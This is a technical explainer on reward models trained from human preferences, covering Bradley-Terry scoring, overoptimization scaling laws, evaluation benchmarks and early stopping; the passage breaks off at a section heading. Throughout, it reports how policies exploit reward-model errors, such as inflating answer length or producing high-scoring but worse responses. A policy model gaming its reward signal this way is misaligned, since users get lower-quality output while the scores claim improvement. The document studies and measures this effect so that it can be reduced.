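# Early stopping, ensembling and regularization for reward models trained on preferences

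## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and two ways it fails

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of language models train it on preferences because most people can pick the better of two summaries, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and adjust the network until the preferred responses tend to get the higher scores. They then use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to select among its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, describes this sequence as the standard two-stage framework for aligning language models with human values.

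A reward model can fail by memorizing the comparisons in its training set, and by giving misleading scores to responses unlike any in that set. The usual remedies come from general machine learning. Early stopping ends training when a measure on held-out data stops improving. Regularization discourages extreme fits, for instance by penalizing large weights. Ensembling combines several reward models. These techniques have a long record of reducing memorization. How much they help with unfamiliar responses is harder to determine and depends on how the model produces its scores and how developers use them.

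### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model using a method that is still in use. They started with a language model they had fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts and added a linear layer with random initial weights, which converts the model's internal representation of a post and its summary into a single number. Annotators compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained the model for one epoch (one full pass over the data) to predict their choices. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

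The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The margin m is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, and the probability of the annotator's choice is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Training minimizes the average of −log P over all comparisons. This is the Bradley-Terry loss.

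Suppose summary A of a post scores 1.3 and summary B scores 0.5, and the annotator preferred A. The margin is 0.8, P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had preferred B, the margin would be −0.8, P would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − P), so training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.31 if the annotator preferred A, and pushes B up towards A with a strength of 0.69 if the annotator preferred B. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even when a pair is already in the right order, which is one reason why long training tends to produce overconfident scores.

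The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Add any amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, and the margin becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

exactly as before. Scores of 101.3 and 100.5 fit the annotator's choice just as well as 1.3 and 0.5. The comparisons therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined, and its value comes from the starting weights and from whatever the network happens to do across prompts.

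Researchers handle this by fixing a zero point after training or by reporting only score differences. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports only differences. A single shift makes averages comparable between reward models, but it does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

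The effect can be large. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, includes one reward model's scores on several public preference datasets. Rejected responses averaged 12.08 in the Arena dataset of chatbot votes, while chosen responses averaged −4.23 in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of short dialogues. This difference does not show that the rejected Arena responses are better than the chosen HH-RLHF responses.

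### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The undetermined constant does not affect which response is kept, because all n responses answer the same prompt.

Larger n means stronger selection. Researchers measure its strength by KL divergence, which expresses how far a distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point, in units called nats. For best-of-n the formula is

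KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

To derive the formula above, let u be the fraction of the policy's possible responses that a given response outscores. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence between these two distributions is given by the formula. If the policy can produce the same response twice, or if scores tie, the true divergence can be smaller, so it is safest to treat the formula as an upper bound. It gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, at n=16 and about 5.9 nats at n=1,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

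The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's own weights so that it produces high-scoring responses without the extra sampling. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on the reward

r(x, y) − λ·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the model it started from, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is λ times the KL divergence from the starting point. They gave two purposes for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was competent in the first place.

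In the ideal solution, π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ). Adding a constant c(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The constant can matter in practice, however. *Rufus-Air* reduced the scores of overlong responses only where the raw score was positive, so which long responses were penalized depended on the arbitrary zero point.

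By 2026 a scalar reward model is usually one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace it with a program that checks the answer. The reason for doing so, according to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), is that scalar reward models remain open to exploitation and have done little for hard reasoning problems. For open-ended tasks, the alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that writes its evaluation as text. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a mixture of rules, scalar-type outcome reward models and generative reward models. The outcome models efficiently provide low-variance signals but are easier for a policy to exploit than the generative ones, which are noisier.

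The *Rufus-Air* team used its scalar reward model in the last training stage, after the stages whose rewards are harder to exploit. That stage raised the policy's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.06 to 89.05, and on creative writing from 38.56 to 52.97. The team kept instruction-following prompts out of the stage because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), one scalar reward model scored both mathematics and chat prompts in joint training, which kept the mathematical gains and added most of the open-ended ones. The developers of DeepSeek's V4 models, however, dropped scalar reward models altogether and had the policy itself act as a generative judge guided by rubrics, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

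### Overfitting and overoptimization

A reward model overfits when it learns patterns in its training comparisons that do not carry over to new ones. Its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score, is then higher on the training comparisons than on held-out ones. Overoptimization is a fault in how the reward model is used, in which optimizing a policy too far towards high scores lowers its true quality while the scores still rise.

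Overfitting can occur without overoptimization. A reward model that ranks 99% of its training comparisons correctly but only 65% of held-out ones has clearly memorized a good deal. Used for best-of-2 sampling, which has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the original policy, it still picks the better of two ordinary responses 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Average quality therefore rises, unless the model's errors fall mostly on the pairs with the widest quality gaps. Less memorization would have produced a larger gain, but a smaller gain is not overoptimization.

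A reward model can also fail without overfitting. Suppose that longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, and that every response in the dataset is shorter than 300 words. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" ranks the training and held-out comparisons equally well, so it has not overfitted. But a policy trained hard against it will write 900-word answers, which score higher than 300-word answers but are worse.

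Lambert makes a similar distinction in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on training from human feedback. In overfitting, training and held-out metrics measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimization the metric was never quite right. This rule is useful, but it understates how much overoptimization can also be a failure of generalization. The length rule was right on every response that anyone compared. It failed on out-of-distribution data, meaning responses unlike those in the training comparisons, and a held-out set drawn from the same source as the training set contains no such responses. Older papers also use the terms loosely. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that optimization against their reward model "eventually overfits", meaning what is now called overoptimization.

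### The gold reward model experiments

Measuring overoptimization takes more judgments of true quality than most teams can buy from annotators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the team held out a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each one while tracking the gold score.

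The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the gains erode. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance a policy can move before true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n=1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later test at n=60,000, about 10 nats.

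For example, one of their prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 responses, the model scored a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but the gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (a better answer won again at n=30,000), and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

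Gao and colleagues distinguished two possible explanations for why quality falls rather than levels off. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain would be real. True quality would still keep rising, so this kind of noise would make gains smaller than they appear but would not cause a decline. They mainly blamed the decline on the policy's outputs shifting away from the training distribution, as in the case of answer length. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a technique that averages out independent noise may not reduce an error that every reward model shares.

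Several other results matter to a practitioner:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.
- Repetition did not replace data. Four epochs on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged from one epoch, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.
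- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the 1.2-billion one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning spent far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a safe limit for one method says little about the other.
- The KL penalty worked like early stopping of the policy's training. It ended the run at a smaller distance without improving the gold score at any given distance, though the team warned that this could depend on their settings.

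The gold and small reward models have the same architecture and may share blind spots that people lack, a weakness the setup's designers acknowledged. The experiments also leave out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want. However, Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern when they had annotators judge policies optimized to varying degrees against an early reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

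Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n up to 8,192. In their theory, the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The smaller term sets the limit, so a team should let the policy move further only as the logarithm of its dataset grows. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a tenth. The evidence firmly excludes growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is weaker for the exact form √log M, since plain log M fits almost as well for the smallest model and slightly better when its labels are noisy.

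### How often people agree

Gold reward models can give perfectly consistent labels, but people disagree, which limits the held-out accuracy that any reward model can reach. In the summarization project, which trained and monitored its annotators closely, two annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons. On a subset of summaries from one model, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

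When two annotators agree 72% of the time, the best accuracy a reward model can reach on single labels is between 72% and about 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If the same share q of annotators sides with the majority on every pair, two random annotators agree with probability q² + (1−q)², so 72% agreement implies a q of about 0.83. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would then match about 83% of single labels. If instead annotators were unanimous on 44% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement would again be 72%, and so would the best possible accuracy. Aouad and colleagues deliberately used noisier labels, drawing them at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, so even the gold reward model would match only about 66% of the labels in its own dataset.

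These ceilings can also be used to detect memorization. If no predictor could match more than 83% of new labels, a reward model that matches 95% of its training labels has learned many choices that another annotator would have reversed. A held-out accuracy of 75% may be close to the ceiling on one dataset and mediocre on another. To tell which, a team needs a sample of comparisons that several people have labelled independently.

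## Choosing the tests before training starts

A team should choose its tests before it trains a reward model. Some tests need data held out from training, and a team that chooses afterwards is tempted to keep whichever test its model scores best on.

The tests can naturally be ordered by how much compute they need. Scoring held-out comparisons or running a public benchmark takes minutes. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that their benchmark takes about 8 minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training such a model took them 64 GPU-hours per epoch, and a single reinforcement learning run took 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. The compute needed for a best-of-n test varies widely with n. The tests that need little compute stay close to the training data, so the more demanding ones mostly add evidence about unfamiliar responses.

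### Kinds of distribution shift

Test data can be unfamiliar in several ways. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates prompt shift from response shift. Under prompt shift, the prompts come from a new source, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts scores summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the responses.

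Outputs optimized against the reward model need their own test category because optimization selects for the reward model's mistakes, whereas a new model's responses are unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to those mistakes. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one response in 1,000. A comparison of two random responses includes such a response 0.2% of the time, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. But a best-of-1,000 sample contains at least one such response 63% of the time, and the reward model will usually score it highest.

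Ordinary response shift is easy to confuse with the shift caused by optimizing against the reward model being tested. For one of their response-shift tests, Lin and colleagues used a model that had already gone through several rounds of preference training. Its outputs had been optimized, but not against the reward models being tested, so the experiment measured ordinary response shift.

### Held-out comparisons, split by prompt

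Preference datasets often contain several comparisons per prompt, so splitting the comparisons at random leaks information between the training and held-out sets. Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt, which yields six pairs, and the team holds out a random tenth of all pairs. The chance that both responses in a held-out pair also appear in training pairs is about 98%. The reward model can then rank the held-out pair from what it memorized about each response, and held-out accuracy will overstate how well it ranks new responses. Keeping each prompt, with all its responses and any near-duplicates, on one side of the split prevents this.

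The held-out set also has to be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.4 with 10,000, and somewhat more if several comparisons share a prompt. Scoring two checkpoints on the same comparisons reduces the standard error of the difference in their accuracy, but it is still 1 percentage point if they disagree on a tenth of 1,000 comparisons.

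A set built this way detects memorization but is a poor guide to overoptimization. An appendix to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The team trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same comparisons, which a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters had labelled without noise. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Their validation loss, the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons, varied slightly. The team then used each model for best-of-n sampling up to n=12,500, about 8.4 nats. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

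This observation comes from only five very small models, and their losses differed little. Validation loss is still useful. Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because training on less data raises the loss and hurts performance. The result suggests only that, among models with the same data and settings, a slightly lower loss does not identify the one that will remain reliable under optimization. Models can score ordinary pairs similarly but differ on the one response in 12,500 that best-of-n keeps.

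### Calibration error

The same held-out comparisons also provide a measure of overconfidence. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response it prefers, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of comparisons grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of comparisons. Suppose one bin has 600 comparisons with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 75%, and the other has 400 with a mean confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

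Calibration and accuracy can change independently. Doubling every score makes the model's predicted probabilities more extreme without changing any rankings, so best-of-n would select the same responses. A team needs good calibration if it uses the probabilities themselves, for example to filter doubtful labels.

"Calibrated" has a second meaning in this literature. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score matches its rank among the policy's responses to the same prompt. It examined ten prompts with 100 responses each, and on most of them the scores differed from the ranks, by amounts that varied between prompts.

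### Comparisons with unfamiliar prompts or responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) shifted prompts and responses separately. They tested a small reward model trained on English summaries by machine-translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
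|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did far more damage than unfamiliar prompts, plausibly because any effect a prompt has equally on both responses' scores cancels out in the difference between them.

LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by replacing, inserting and deleting random words. With mild changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With severe changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. Excellent calibration does not make a model useful, since one that gives every pair a probability near 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which response is better. The experiment used one small model and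 artificial shifts, so the percentages will not transfer to other settings. The overconfidence under mild shift is the main concern, because a policy early in training produces slightly unfamiliar responses of this kind.

Testing on comparisons from new sources can reveal differences between methods that perform equally well on data from the training source. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons, and its implicit reward scores a response by how much training has raised that response's probability. On held-out data from the training source, the ordinary reward models won 52% of the experiments, no better than chance. On data from other sources, they won more than 90%, with an average advantage of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7. They also led to a better policy. After two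 rounds of further training, a 2-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4 with the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

This suggests building two small extra test sets, one with prompts from a domain the training data lacks and one with familiar prompts answered by the policy that the reward model will later score. Keeping them separate shows which kind of shift causes a drop. *RMGAP* (2026) also rephrases the prompts and checks whether the ranking of the responses changes, which any team can copy. A reward model can pick the right response and still rank the rest inconsistently across paraphrases.

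### What a public benchmark predicts

A public benchmark is a ready-made shifted test set with published scores for comparison. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists benchmarks for long documents, mathematics, images and individual users' preferences, so a team can often find one close to its own use case.

RewardBench 2 is a general-purpose benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used, which reduces the risk that developers have trained on them. In five domains the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. This is much harder than ranking pairs, since a model that gets 80% of pairs right would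 pass only 51% of such items if its errors were independent. The ties domain contains questions with several valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The reward model must score every valid answer above every invalid one, and it gets further credit if the gap between valid and invalid answers exceeds the spread among the valid ones.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in best-of-n selection. They drew 16 responses per prompt from the model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Across 113 reward models, this score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of best-of-16 selection.

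That correlation is strong, but it comes from best-of-16 sampling, which selects far less strongly than the best-of-12,500 that Coste and colleagues used to look for overoptimization. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak generator, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less and the results were less informative.

The reinforcement learning tests were 17 experiments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. All started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

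| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own lineage, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 from the policy's lineage, with other training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

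The benchmark identified the sabotaged reward models, but above a score of about 50 it stopped predicting PPO results. The best policy scored 60.7, and it was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, which were also the best at best-of-16, barely improved the policy. They were built from a different post-trained model than the policy was, although both post-trained models came from the same base model. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

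Three runs are weak evidence for a general rule about lineage, and the cause remains unclear. It still seems right to follow the advice of Malik and colleagues, who recommend applying the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own family instead of downloading the top-ranked model itself.

Adding other general benchmarks would not have helped, because RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the others tested on the same 17 reward models, though the sabotaged models inflate these figures. When the goal is to match individual users' preferences, benchmarks predict even best-of-n results less well. The best of three benchmarks compared in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

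### Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and policy quality under tighter control. They fine-tuned ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured accuracy on the original RewardBench and the fraction of the attainable improvement that a policy achieved:

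(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the imperfect reward model, and π* the policy optimized in the same way against the gold model. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this fraction for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Calibration error was only weakly correlated with the fraction, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

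Accuracy would settle the matter if independent, normally distributed noise were the only error in the scores. The real share of an apparent gain would then be

sin²(180° × (a − ½)),

where a is the accuracy against noise-free labels. The formula follows from the probability that two correlated normal variables have the same sign. It gives 21% at an accuracy of 65%, half at 75% and 79% at 85%. Wen and colleagues computed this curve numerically and found pairs that lay well off it. With one gold model, the gold score hardly ever fell as n grew. With another, it fell for nearly every reward model, at comparable accuracies. Something other than independent noise was at work, as Gao and colleagues had also concluded.

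Their results also bear on how to build a test set:

- Prompts should match the intended use. For best-of-n on mathematics, accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on any other category managed 0.34 at most.
- For best-of-n, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one, presumably because the policy soon stops writing poor ones.
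- With a fixed annotation budget, labelling more responses per prompt helped to predict best-of-n results but made no clear difference for PPO.

Accuracy falls short partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed policy gradient methods, which include PPO. These methods raise a response's probability according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. If three likely responses score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order, accuracy is perfect but training gets almost no signal. The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000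 thus makes this minimum time ten times longer, other things equal.

They tested the idea on a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, training five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. Because multiplying all scores by c multiplies the variance by c², they first put every model on a common scale. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by squeezing the gold reward model's scores together without changing their order. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's response pairs correctly. After one epoch of policy training, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were few reward models, and one was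 built to have low variance despite perfect accuracy, so the negative correlation with accuracy should not be taken as a general rule.

Higher variance in a reward model's scores speeds up policy training but doesn't ensure that the policy improves in the right direction. One public reward model in the experiments had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training on it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise with them. Even among better reward models, the best choice differed from policy to policy. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. Measuring variance takes little compute and no labels. It involves sampling about ten responses per prompt from the starting policy, scoring them on a common scale, and averaging the variance within prompts.

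The two groups seem to disagree about whether the test responses should come from the policy itself. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's responses. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked 76% of pairs of those responses correctly but 59% of pairs of the policy's own, and reward models of this kind trained policies badly. The results probably differ because the groups produced their reward models differently. Reversed labels make a reward model worse on responses from every source, so a test on any source can detect the damage, whereas a mismatch between the training responses and the policy's responses shows up only in tests on the policy's own responses. Most teams that train on public preference data face that mismatch and should test for it.

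Much of the same group followed up with *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which argues that some ranking errors are harmless because a response that scores below the policy's current average will generally lose probability anyway. Their adjusted accuracy therefore counts an error only if a rejected response outscores both the preferred response and that average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Wen and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.61, but their reversed labels produced unusually clear gradations in quality. The lower figure is probably more realistic for choosing among reward models from different developers.

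### A best-of-n curve scored by an independent judge

Of the ways to put optimization pressure on a reward model, best-of-n sampling takes the least compute. Plotting an independent judge's average score for the selected responses against n, or against the KL divergence, shows whether true quality keeps rising, levels off or falls.

A team does not need fresh samples for each n. Coste and colleagues used an estimator that gets the whole curve from one batch. Draw N responses to a prompt and sort them from the lowest reward-model score to the highest. The response in position i is the best of a random subset of size n if it belongs to the subset and the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. This has probability

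C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weight each response's judge score by this probability and add up. For N=4 and n=2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At n=N all the weight falls on a single response, so the right end of the curve is noisy and it pays to draw more samples than the largest n of interest.

Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, 256 responses per prompt would take about 14 GPU-hours and reach a KL divergence of 4.5 nats.

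The judge can be a larger reward model, a strong language model or, for a small sample, people. It should not be trained on the same comparisons as the reward model, and preferably should not share its base model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank outputs from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do, and a judge with the same bias would hide the error. The judge should also be tested on pairs of responses to a single prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge can agree well with the reference labels overall and still rank responses to the same prompt poorly. Such a judge's scores mostly reflect which prompts tend to get good answers.

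If the judge is sound, a falling curve is clear evidence of a problem, but a rising curve is weaker evidence that there isn't one. Even at n=12,500, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe unless they added label noise to the training data. Best-of-n also selects only from what the starting policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare kinds of response common.

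### A short reinforcement learning run

Only a training run shows how the reward model handles a policy that has adapted to it. The run should use the intended policy, prompts and algorithm, since Malik et al. and Razin et al. both found that results depend on which reward model is paired with which policy.

A rising reward is weak evidence that the policy is improving. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models that had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other collapsed. A team should therefore score saved checkpoints with the independent judge and a few ordinary benchmarks, and record KL divergence and response length. It should also include late checkpoints in the comparison. Malik and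 colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which is reasonable for comparing peak quality but hides any later decline.

A test run that is too short can mislead because it mostly measures how quickly the policy improves at first. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training with some imperfect reward models worked better than training with the gold model for the first couple of epochs, but with longer training the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. The number of steps needed also varies. When Coste and colleagues moved to reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the policy changed more slowly, and they had to double the run from 3,000 to 6,000 steps before the differences between methods became clear. It is therefore better to fix in advance the KL divergence the test run must reach, rather than a number of steps, and to set it at least as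 high as the planned final run will go.

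## How many epochs to train, and when to stop

Once the tests are in place, a team has to decide how many times to train the reward model on each comparison. Each training step uses a batch of comparisons to adjust the weights slightly, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. With too few steps the model is undertrained, and with too many it can overfit.

For several years, reward models were usually trained for one epoch, because early ones got worse on held-out data in the second. In later experiments, a second epoch often does no harm, and whether it helps can depend on the learning rate. With early stopping, a team doesn't have to guess the number of epochs in advance, because training ends when performance on held-out data stops improving.

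### The early-stopping procedure

Early stopping requires choosing how often to evaluate, what to measure, how long to wait for an improvement, and which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to keep.

A reward model should be evaluated several times per epoch, since it can pass its best point before the first epoch ends. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 comparisons in batches of 128. An epoch was only about 53 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. Five to ten evaluations per epoch are usually enough to see a turning point. They add little compute to a large run, because scoring a pair takes about a third of the compute of training on it. Ten evaluations on 2,000 held-out pairs add about 2.5% to the compute for an epoch of 270,000 comparisons. On a dataset as small as Wang's, they would double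 the compute, but the total would still be small.

The decision to stop is normally based on held-out accuracy or held-out loss. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why trained policies write longer answers. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse, since it changes only when a pair switches order. Wang and colleagues had 352 validation pairs. If two checkpoints disagree on a tenth of a set that size, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.7 percentage points, which is probably larger than the difference between neighbouring checkpoints. Loss changes whenever a margin does, so its curve is often smoother, but it can also rise without any change in the ranking.

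Patience is the number of evaluations in a row without a new best result after which the team stops training. Suppose the held-out loss at successive evaluations is 0.60, 0.56, 0.55, 0.56, 0.54, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59. With a patience of 1, training ends at the fourth evaluation and the team keeps the third checkpoint. With a patience of 3, training continues to the eighth and the team keeps the fifth, which has a lower loss.

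Patience matters less for reward models than for networks that train for hundreds of epochs. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) used a patience of 10 in a simulation with tiny networks. For their real reward models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and kept the one that did best on validation data. When the whole run lasts one or two epochs, finishing it takes little extra compute and shows whether a bad evaluation result was temporary.

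A team should keep the best checkpoint, even if it isn't the last. Wang and colleagues took the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss plus the final one, ran all four on the benchmark RewardBench, and reported the highest score. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it makes the reported score slightly too high, because the same benchmark was used to choose the model and to evaluate it. A team should choose on one set of comparisons and report results on another. It can also average several checkpoints from the run, a variant of the weight averaging covered later. The choice also depends on how good the selection measure is. In the five-seed experiment by Coste and colleagues, a slightly lower validation loss did not identify the model that withstood optimization.

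### Stopping midway is not the same as a shorter run

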